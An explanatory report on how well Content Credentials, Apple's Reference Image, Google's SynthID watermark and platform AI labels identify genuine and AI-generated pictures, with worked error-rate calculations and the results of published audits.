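A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements, and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that the statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. The photographer could have asked the neighbours to wade through the water for effect, and the camera would still have signed the picture. A newspaper could also print the picture with a caption that blames a burst dam for a flood caused by rain.

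The signed time and place can at least contradict some false captions, since a photograph taken in March can't show a flood in June. But many of the old photographs that people recycle were taken before the standard existed.

A true record can also be incomplete. If somebody screenshots an AI-generated picture, opens the screenshot in an editing program and exports it, the program may sign an accurate manifest that begins when the screenshot was opened and doesn't mention AI. A careful reader will therefore check whether the history starts with a camera or an editing program.

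The signer is usually a company, not the photographer. Under the standard, the signature comes from the vendor whose hardware or software made the manifest, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification that lets people add a verified name. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. A camera maker's signature is good evidence of how the camera behaved, but not of whether the photographer was honest.

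The word "authenticity" in the coalition's name may lead people to expect more than the standard provides. In C2PA's glossary, it refers to facts that software can verify as free from tampering. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security study, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that content truthfully represents events in the world, which is closer to what most people mean. They argue that promotional material for the standard has sometimes overstated what it delivers.

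### Why a missing record proves nothing

Most cameras and phones in use are too old to write these records, and people can leave the feature switched off on newer ones. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes also strip existing records, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

Suppose a feed contains 900 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, and that 5% of the genuine pictures but none of the fakes arrive with a valid camera record. That leaves 855 genuine pictures and 100 fakes without one, so 10.5% of the pictures without a record are fake. The share in the whole feed is 10%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing record.

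If 95% of the genuine pictures had records, only 45 of them would lack one, and a picture without a record would have a 69% chance of being fake. A missing record is informative only when nearly every honest source provides one and nearly every platform preserves it. A single publisher could reach that point sooner on its own website. If a broadcaster signed every video it posted there, an unsigned one would be suspicious even if other sites signed nothing.

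### The case for signing genuine pictures

The best argument for Content Credentials is that they can help honest photographers, who have good reason to keep them, show that their pictures are genuine. This argument holds even if people who post fakes remove the credentials, as they have good reason to do. As generators improve and their visible flaws disappear, it may be easier to prove that some pictures are genuine than to prove that others are fake.

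Some of the standard's supporters have moved towards this view. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), an article on AI disinformation in Ukraine for the Japanese site ITmedia, draws on a provenance summit held in Tokyo. Kodera writes that people first hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but that its role is being reversed now that AI can produce video indistinguishable from the real thing. The main example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has had to deal with such fakes in wartime.

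Signed records could also reduce the liar's dividend. If the phone that filmed the Nigerian video had signed it, and the woman who posted it had shared the original file, the senator's aide would have had to explain how an AI-generated video got a phone maker's signature, which is much harder than dismissing a detector's score. But a signature would not persuade everyone. People who believed an AI double had replaced Benjamin Netanyahu might well have distrusted any record made on equipment his office controlled.

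### Adoption by late 2026

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write Content Credentials. Sony and Nikon followed, and PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* also lists Canon among the adopters. In December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* still covered only photos, a serious gap when so many of the fakes in the Iran war were videos. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence for Sony's service for sharing proof of capture.

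Phones matter more than cameras for breaking news, because witnesses rarely carry a separate camera. Google's Pixel 10 writes Content Credentials. Apple instead built its own system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026. In a special camera mode, the sensor signs the data it captures, and Apple's cloud servers turn that data into a reference picture that nobody can alter, which Apple (2026) compares to a digital negative. The user can still edit the ordinary photograph, and viewers can compare it with the reference picture.

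Apple's Reference Image mode solves a problem that C2PA leaves open by letting viewers see the original instead of relying on an editing program's account of the changes. But a photographer who crops out a bystander for privacy would reveal that person again by sharing the reference picture. Users have to switch the mode on, and at launch they could not take reference pictures in the EU or use the feature at all in China. Apple argues that standards such as C2PA help but remain vulnerable to compromise (Mendes, 2026, *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro's new Reference Image camera mode works*). Even if Apple is right, a second system creates more work for newsrooms and platforms, which now have to support both.

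C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure counts organisations and does not measure how many news pictures carry a record. The BBC has been involved from the start, and Sony offers news organisations a version of its service. But Kodera reports that Japanese television stations cannot send the records over the air with their programmes. Auditors have tested how often social media platforms show the records that reach them.

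### Recovering a lost record

Critics object that a record which disappears on upload is of little use to people who see news on social media. C2PA's answer is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Software can find this copy through an invisible watermark in the picture that contains a reference to the manifest, or through a fingerprint, a code that describes what the picture looks like. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays much the same when somebody resizes or compresses the file. Version 2.1 of the standard introduced a common method for software to retrieve manifests in this way, according to Digimarc, a watermarking company.

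The recovered record is weaker evidence than the original one. Its hash belongs to the original file and won't match the resized copy, so the software can establish only that the two pictures are similar. Suppose the first photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest had a manifest in a repository. The altered version, in which she weeps, might have a fingerprint similar enough to retrieve that manifest. A viewer who saw the thumbnail of the calm original would spot the deception. But if the software displayed only a notice that it had found a valid record, the genuine picture's record would make the fake more credible. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes an attack in which someone deliberately designs a picture to match somebody else's record.

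Recovery also works only if somebody pays for the repository and if the platform or the reader's software searches it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that watermarks and signed records are most useful when one can be used to find the other, and that a conflict between them gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

### The flying pug and other misused signatures

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update for its Z6III camera that supported a new service for signing photographs. Within about two weeks, a user, Adam Horshack, had found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes one of his demonstrations, which used an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He used a second camera, which did not sign its pictures, to help disguise the image as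 a Nikon raw file. He then got the Z6III to sign it by using the camera's multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one.

The camera had signed a false statement, and everything after that worked as designed, so Horshack did not have to break the hash or the signature. Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

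Revocation is the standard's remedy for such cases, but it works only if the reader's software checks for it. Golaszewski and colleagues tested a forged Nikon picture months after the revocation in November 2025. Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid, another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The specification makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because software usually asks an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that software download a complete list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal much less.

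Their study found other weaknesses:

- They replaced the timestamp on a signed picture, and the checking tools displayed the new date without any warning.
- They changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool accepted the file and displayed the false location. The phone had left the location out of the hash, which the standard permits so that people can remove it later.
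- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA's specification covers part of the second problem. It advises signers to include such metadata in the hash where possible, and it holds them responsible for a location only if they repeat it in their signed statements. Few readers who see a false location beside a valid signature will know this. The disagreements between tools are also hard for C2PA to prevent, because C2PA (2025) defines the requirements but not how companies implement them.

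Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. They report that Google and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Researchers and an enthusiast demonstrated these attacks, and fooling a camera still takes far more skill than typing a prompt. A valid record therefore remains useful evidence for a newsroom as one check among several, although a fake with a valid signature could be more convincing than one without.

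Photographing a screen takes less skill. A camera pointed at a good display will sign a picture of whatever the display shows. Developers raised this objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's service checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, which should stop simple attempts.

### Witnesses who need to stay anonymous

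After the strike on the school in Minab, journalists relied partly on eyewitness videos. A signed time and location would have saved them work and made it harder to dismiss the footage as old. The same details could have led the authorities to the people filming. Even without a location, using the same certificate for several pictures could link them to one device.

C2PA replies that the records are voluntary and don't have to name anyone. It strongly encourages developers to let users choose what a record includes. Someone who handles the file later can also remove a statement from an earlier manifest, and the new manifest discloses the removal. For example, a witness could send the full record to a journalist privately, and the newspaper could remove the location from the record before publishing the picture.

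These protections work only if a frightened person knows what the file contains. The location and time are what a witness most needs to remove, but checkers often rely on them most. Wider adoption could also give viewers good reason to doubt an honest witness who had removed the record, because in the example where 95% of genuine pictures had records, a picture without one was probably fake. Apple also promises its users anonymity, but InfoQ reports that developers are concerned this promise depends on Apple's own cloud.

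### Cost to small outlets

Anyone can use the specification without permission, but a newsroom needs equipment that supports it. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, and Sony charges for its service. The newsroom's editing software and website must also preserve the records, and an outlet that wants to sign in its own name needs a certificate from an approved issuer. A large broadcaster can assign engineers to this, but a local paper with four staff probably can't. If viewers came to expect a record, they might trust the broadcaster's pictures more than the paper's, even if the paper was just as honest.

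Some of these costs should fall as more phones and editing programs include signing, as the Pixel 10 already does. A small outlet can then publish signed pictures under the phone maker's or software company's certificate without arranging its own. It can also use public tools to check the records on pictures from readers, if they send the original files and not screenshots.

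## SynthID: an invisible watermark and its public detector

A screenshot removes a picture's Content Credential but usually keeps an invisible watermark, because the watermark is part of the pixels. Google DeepMind introduced one such watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind designed and tested the version for images.

### How SynthID marks a picture

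Some early invisible watermarks hid a message in the least important digits of the pixel values, where common edits could easily destroy it. SynthID uses two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. One network, the encoder, marks a finished picture by changing it very slightly. The other, the decoder, gives any picture a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked it and low if not.

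DeepMind trains the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks some pictures, and the training software edits both marked and unmarked pictures as an ordinary user might, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating them. The decoder then scores each picture, and the software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. After many rounds, the encoder produces patterns that survive these edits well enough for the decoder to recognise them.

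The change also has to stay invisible. If f is the encoder, g the decoder, x a picture and τ a random edit, training looks for the f and g that make the average of this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ measures how wrong the decoder's answer is, so the first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The distance d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A higher ε would make the watermark easier to detect after heavy editing, but people might notice it.

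DeepMind's staff compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, aiming for a watermark so faint that they could identify the marked copy only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Outside raters then looked for visible flaws in 1,000 generated pictures. SynthID-O, the version DeepMind offers to partners, added fewer flaws than any of seven rival watermarks. Black-and-white pictures and logos in flat colours are harder to mark invisibly, and DeepMind can choose to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

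Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator. DeepMind can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't recall pictures that people have already shared, so it has to keep older watermarks readable.

### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be for a picture to count as watermarked. To show what depends on that threshold, suppose a watermark is a fixed message of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 48 bits from every picture and counts how many match the message. SynthID does not work this way, but several of its rivals use similar methods.

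An unmarked picture contains no message, so each of the 48 bits matches by chance half the time, and on average 24 match. About 465 million of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit sequences match the message in at least 40 places, so a detector that requires at least 40 matches will give a false alarm for about 1.7 in every million unmarked pictures.

Suppose someone compresses a marked picture so heavily that the detector reads each bit correctly only 90% of the time. On average about 43 bits will match, but in some pictures too few will match to reach the threshold.

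| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Share of heavily compressed marked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | about 359,000 | 0.07% |
| 40 of 48 | about 1,650 | 4.6% |
| 44 of 48 | fewer than 1 | 53% |

Requiring 44 matches almost eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses more than half of the marked pictures. With copies good enough for it to read 99% of the bits correctly, the detector would miss only about one marked picture in 8,000, even at the strictest threshold. This is why the fact-checkers who examined the fake Maduro picture looked for a cleaner copy before they tested it.

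Even a low false alarm rate can produce many errors when a detector checks a large number of images. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines eventually to check most of what people share online. A platform that scanned a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them at a rate of 0.1%, and about 1,700 at a rate of 1.7 in a million.

The bits in real watermarking systems do not behave like fair coins, so this formula can give the wrong rate. DeepMind's method instead compares a new picture's score with the scores of known examples. Suppose only 3 of 9,999 unmarked examples scored at least as high as the new picture. The method adds one to both numbers, which gives 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate of up to 0.1%, the software reports a watermark. The calculation is reliable only if the examples resemble the pictures that people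 will submit.

SynthID-O can also carry a 136-bit message, which can identify the company or system that made a picture. DeepMind kept this message separate from the detection score, so the decoder can find a watermark even when the message is too damaged to read.

### What DeepMind's tests found

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O by marking 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and editing them in 30 ways, including colour changes, added text, noise and rotation. They set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would give a false alarm under the strongest edits. WAM, a watermark from Meta's researchers, was the best rival overall.

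| Edits to the marked picture | Found by SynthID-O | Found by WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Cropping, rotation and similar edits, at full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations of edits, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Even with full-strength edits, SynthID-O flagged marked pictures about 1,000 times as often as unmarked ones. If 10% of the pictures in a feed were marked, about 99% of the detector's flags would be correct. The same calculation gave 12% to 40% for unaided viewers in the experiments. A positive result from the detector is therefore much stronger evidence than a person's suspicion.

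These results come from the developer and cover the partner version, not the public detector. They also don't cover every way a picture can degrade. EBU Spotlight saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture, and people often share news pictures this way.

The main text of the DeepMind paper doesn't disclose the networks' internal structure, the training pictures or the threshold that Google uses in its live service. This secrecy makes the watermark harder to attack, but outsiders have to take much of the watermark's performance on trust. They can't easily measure it through the public website either. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site's terms ban bulk checking by software and that its documents give no accuracy rates.

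### The public detector and who uses the watermark

Google opened SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Journalists and researchers had used an early version since May 2025, and the public had been able to check pictures in the Gemini app since November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

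The new website checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini reads only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's checking page reads only OpenAI's. Somebody who doesn't know where a picture came from can now check for all four at once. For video and audio, the site also indicates which segments carry a watermark. That would help with a clip such as Netanyahu's Farsi address, which combined real footage with a fake voice.

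Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Most people will not mind these conditions, but a journalist with a confidential picture might.

By October, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, and Search, Gemini and Chrome were handling over a million requests a day to check for the watermark, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. On 19 May, the total for images and videos was just over 100 billion, according to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). The total therefore grew by more than half a billion a day, or several hundred newly marked images and videos for every request to check one.

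The 180 billion total may count individual video frames, as an earlier total in the DeepMind paper did. If so, a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second adds 240 to it. Most of the marked items were probably never meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. In June, Apple (2026) announced that pictures from Image Playground, its image generator, would carry the watermark. The marking began with iOS 27.2, which came out in the last week of October, according to Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here's what's new* (2026). WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) notes that the iPhone itself cannot read the watermark, so users have to go to Google's website. Google had listed support for Apple's pictures as coming "soon", and Macworld later tested an edited iPhone photograph and found the watermark.

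Google has made its visible mark optional. On 14 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the invisible SynthID would remain. Losing the visible mark changes little for people who want to deceive, since they could already crop it out. It matters more when somebody shares an AI picture without considering that it might mislead. Without a visible mark to alert everyone who sees the picture, SynthID helps only those who suspect something and run a check.

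### What each answer means

DeepMind's method allows the detector to report that it found a watermark, that it found none, or that the result is uncertain. The uncertain result is useful when a score would be plausible for both a marked picture and an unmarked one. It lets the operator limit both false alarms and missed watermarks, but it leaves some users without a definite answer.

The public website shows only two results, "watermark detected" and "watermark not detected". According to its FAQ, the negative result means the software did not confidently detect a watermark. A borderline picture and a picture with no watermark therefore seem to get the same result, although a journalist would want to treat them differently. Borderline scores might also explain why Google's detector gave opposite results for the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. A small difference between two copies,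 or an update to the decoder, could move such a score across the threshold. Google has not confirmed this explanation.

A positive result does not show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it, and this matters more now that Apple has adopted the watermark. KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* lists five Apple tools that add it, three of which edit ordinary photographs. Using the Clean Up tool to remove a rubbish bin from a beach photo, for example, adds the watermark to a picture of a real beach. The privacy edit to Ro Khanna's football photograph had already caused similar confusion, and millions of iPhone users can now cause it without knowing the watermark exists.

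The detector can also miss small edits. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of recolouring a small flower in the background, which may be too small a change for SynthID to mark. Edits of that size can matter in a news photograph, where a badge or a street sign may be no larger than the flower.

### Why "no watermark found" does not mean "real"

Many AI-generated pictures never had a SynthID watermark. Google's detector does not read Meta's or ByteDance's watermarks, and OpenAI's older pictures date from before it adopted SynthID. The website describes itself as "not a general AI detector", and according to its FAQ, a picture may still be AI-generated if no watermark is found.

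Open-weight models leave the largest gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can mark every picture before the user receives it, but it cannot ensure this for a copy on someone else's machine, even if a law requires it to mark its output. Some open-weight developers do provide watermarks. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, has used one, but Gowal and colleagues consider that type inferior to newer methods.

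DeepMind could publish SynthID's image encoder and decoder for developers of open-weight models to use, but attackers would then have them too. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the watermark much easier to remove, and they list better security for open models as future work.

How useful a clean result is depends on which generators people use. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and 60 of those carry SynthID. A perfect detector would find the 60 and leave 940 pictures, of which 40, or 4.3%, would be AI-generated. That is lower than the 10% in the whole feed, so a clean result is mildly reassuring. The feed is a better model of a propaganda campaign if most of the AI pictures come from people who deliberately chose tools without the watermark. If only 10 of the 100 carried it, 90 of the remaining 990 pictures, or 9.1%, would be AI-generated, and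 a clean result would mean almost nothing.

### Removal and forgery

People can remove or forge watermarks. EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have built tools that they say strip SynthID. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That should stop many casual users, but a government or a well-funded campaign can put in more effort.

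Removing a watermark leaves a fake looking like any other unmarked picture. Forging one may do more harm, because it makes a genuine photograph appear AI-generated. A politician could then dismiss a real recording by citing a positive result from a detector that people have good reason to trust. To guard against this, DeepMind has explored keeping fingerprints of the pictures its generators produce, so that a forgery would need both a valid watermark and a match in the database to pass as AI-generated. Storing fingerprints costs money, however, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so the company would have to delete old entries.

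### Detectors that need no watermark

Statistical detectors do not need a watermark, so they could help with open-weight models. Nvidia uses SynthID and has also designed a Synthetic Video Detector for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. It says the detector will eventually work on live streams.

A statistical detector has a harder task than a watermark decoder. DeepMind chooses the pattern its decoder looks for and can put the same pattern in the output of future generators. The makers of a statistical detector have to learn the traces that existing generators leave, and the next generator may leave different or fainter ones. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. They have an interest in saying so, but Bengio and colleagues cite a performance drop of about 50% on real-world deepfakes, which supports the claim.

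The error rates of these tools change with the generator, the compression and the threshold. EBU Spotlight published no rates from its trial of Nvidia's detector, so a newsroom can't use the trial to estimate how often the tool would miss a clip from a recently released generator. The newsroom would need to run its own test on recent real and synthetic clips of known origin, after passing them through the platforms where it expects to find such clips.

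Such a test has to be fairly large. If a detector made no mistakes on 200 genuine clips, its actual false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a feed of 1,000 clips with 10 fakes would produce about 15 false alarms, more than the number of fakes.

A detector's percentage can also look more precise than it is. The 96.9% score for Netanyahu's coffee shop video, for example, didn't show how often the tool was wrong about genuine videos. Even when a statistical detector is right, it usually can't establish which company's system made a file. If it flags a clip in which no watermark is found, the clip may come from an unmarked generator or the flag may be a false alarm. A journalist still has to look for the original footage or a witness to find out which.

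## Audits of whether platforms label AI-generated posts

Few people will run a detector on every picture they see, but a platform can read the marks in each uploaded file and show a label. In 2024 several large companies promised to do this. TikTok announced in May that it would automatically label uploads that carried Content Credentials. It also promised to add Content Credentials to downloads later, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). Meta, LinkedIn and Google made similar commitments to help people recognise AI content.

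Meta began labelling more widely the same month. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw its label on more than 330 million items on Instagram, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). This figure doesn't show what share of AI posts had a label, because nobody knows how many AI posts there were. Auditors avoid this problem by uploading files they made with AI.

### One video on eight platforms

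For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers have to click to open, and did not mention AI. None of the platforms kept the Content Credential or let users see it.

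A test with one video can show that a system fails, but it can't measure how often. The platforms had also made different commitments. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had committed only to labelling images, and Snapchat seems to have had no connection with C2PA. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. The other companies did not respond or would not comment on the record.

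### Tests with more files

Indicator published a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, Indicator made 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

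In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test on the same platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

The most recent audit comes from Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September they asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image or video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also uploaded the eight videos to YouTube. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label.

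| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two tests used different generators, so the columns are not strictly comparable, and one video more or less would change YouTube's September figure by over 12 percentage points. Instagram's rise is still too large to dismiss. Instagram apparently did not read Content Credentials at all in March, but it had probably started to by September, when it was labelling files from Google and OpenAI that carried them.

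### Deepfakes already in circulation

A platform has its best chance of labelling an AI-generated post when an auditor uploads a fresh file with its marks intact. Posts in a real feed may have been screenshotted or passed through several apps, which can remove those marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts in late August, using search terms such as "war", "storm" and "trump" and AI terms such as "deepfake", and examined 500 of them by eye.

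Of the 400 posts examined from the ordinary search terms, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if it showed clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes they found, including those from the AI search terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

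### Where a label gets lost

A viewer sees a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives until upload, the platform can read that type of mark, and the label appears where people look. If each step worked for 90% of files, and the failures were unrelated, only about 66% of AI posts would have a visible label.

Most big generators now add a machine-readable mark to their output. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had one, and the other two came from Luma, whose tools added only a visible watermark. OpenAI seems to have started adding Content Credentials to videos made through its developer tools. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added none, but the video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site had one.

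A platform can read the marks on an upload and label the post before stripping them. The harm therefore comes when somebody downloads the file and posts it on another platform. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file, as it had promised in 2024.

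Platforms can also fail to label a file whose mark is intact, because they look for different marks. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, analysed Indicator's March results and found that Meta AI recorded an image's AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, the descriptive fields stored in a file. Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a Content Credential.

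| Platform | Meta AI's metadata | OpenAI's Content Credential | Google's Content Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | recognised for some images | not read | not read |
| LinkedIn | not read | recognised | recognised |
| Pinterest | recognised | recognised | missed |

TikTok and YouTube did not recognise the Meta AI images either. Pinterest missed Google's records because Google used a more complex version of the standard than OpenAI did.

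This explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. Each recognised two of the three generators. LinkedIn would have labelled a picture from Google's generator but not one from Meta's, and Pinterest would have done the reverse. IPTC recommends that every generator add both kinds of mark.

Unmarked AI pictures are difficult to recognise, but that doesn't explain these failures, because the pictures had marks and a competitor was already reading each mark that one platform missed. The evidence supports Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that the platforms have the engineers to fix this and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

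Viewers also can't assume that a platform will keep recognising content from the same AI tools. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools in March, but in September it failed to label the one OpenAI video in the test.

Finally, a platform may recognise a file as AI-generated without telling users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Other platforms put the label where few people will find it. Users' own disclosures can also be hard to find. AI Forensics' 2025 study *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that TikTok users often buried them in long lists of hashtags.

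YouTube used to put its label in the description, but in May 2026 it moved the label for realistic AI content onto short videos and below the player for long ones (YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*). In August, Rijsbosch and colleagues still found the label only in the description on 18% of the labelled posts they collected from YouTube and 40% of those from Instagram. Seven of the 36 labels in their upload test also seem to have appeared only there. Without those seven, just under half of the 59 uploads had a label that viewers could see at once.

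Judging by Meta's own figures, few people would probably click to find out more. In October 2024, Instagram users saw AI labels more than a trillion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them just over 60 million times, or about six in every 100,000 views.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and that the platform never labels a real one. If it labels half of the AI pictures, 100 of the 900 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. An unlabelled picture then still has an 11% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for the whole feed. The table shows the same calculation for the labelling rates found in the audits.

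| Share of AI pictures labelled | Unlabelled pictures | AI-generated pictures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram, March) | 971 | 171 (18%) |
| 33% (deepfakes from ordinary searches) | 935 | 135 (14%) |
| 50% | 900 | 100 (11%) |
| 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest, March) | 867 | 67 (8%) |
| 82% (Instagram, September) | 835 | 35 (4%) |

At Instagram's March labelling rate, viewers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. The September rate would make a missing label quite good evidence that a post was not AI-generated, provided that the platform recognised other people's uploads as well as the auditors' fresh files. The 33% figure for deepfakes in circulation suggests that platforms are much worse at recognising those.

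The average also doesn't show which AI pictures stay unlabelled. Suppose 20 of the 200 come from people who want to deceive and have removed every mark. If the platform labelled all the others, only 20 of the 820 unlabelled pictures, or 2.4%, would be AI-generated, but all 20 would be meant to deceive. Platforms that got better at reading marks would therefore mostly label more AI pictures from people who share them carelessly or openly, and far fewer from propagandists.

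### Real photographs with an AI label

Platforms sometimes label real pictures as AI-generated, although the calculation assumed they never do. In 2024, photographers found Meta's "Made with AI" label on their own work. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it, The Verge reported. Several Photoshop tools could trigger the label even if AI had left 99% of the picture untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024).

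The editing software had correctly recorded that somebody used an AI tool, and Meta's systems had read the record correctly. The mistake was in the label's wording, which indicated that AI had made the whole picture. The label on lightly edited content surprised many creators, according to Meta's account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both making and editing. Two months later it announced another change to make the label less of a penalty for photographers who had used an AI feature on a real photo (PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024)). Posts with signs of AI editing now have no label on the post itself, but users can find the information in a menu, according to Meta's help page.

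Meta's rule puts the notice for AI-edited images in a menu. This is fairer to someone who only removed a dust spot, but it also hides the notice for some serious alterations. The White House's image of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest was a real photograph altered to show her in tears. If the file had carried a signal for AI editing, its notice would also have gone in the menu.

None of these audits tested platforms by uploading genuine photographs, so the false alarm rate of platform labels is unknown. The posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined allow a rough estimate. They found no clear sign of generation or manipulation in 323 of the 500 posts, and five of those 323 had an AI label. Some of the five may have been fakes that the researchers did not recognise, so at most about 1.5% of the genuine posts were wrongly labelled. At that rate, the platform in the example would label 12 of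 the 800 real pictures. If it also labelled half of the AI pictures, roughly one label in nine would be wrong. A label would still be much better evidence than the unaided judgement of viewers in the detection experiments.

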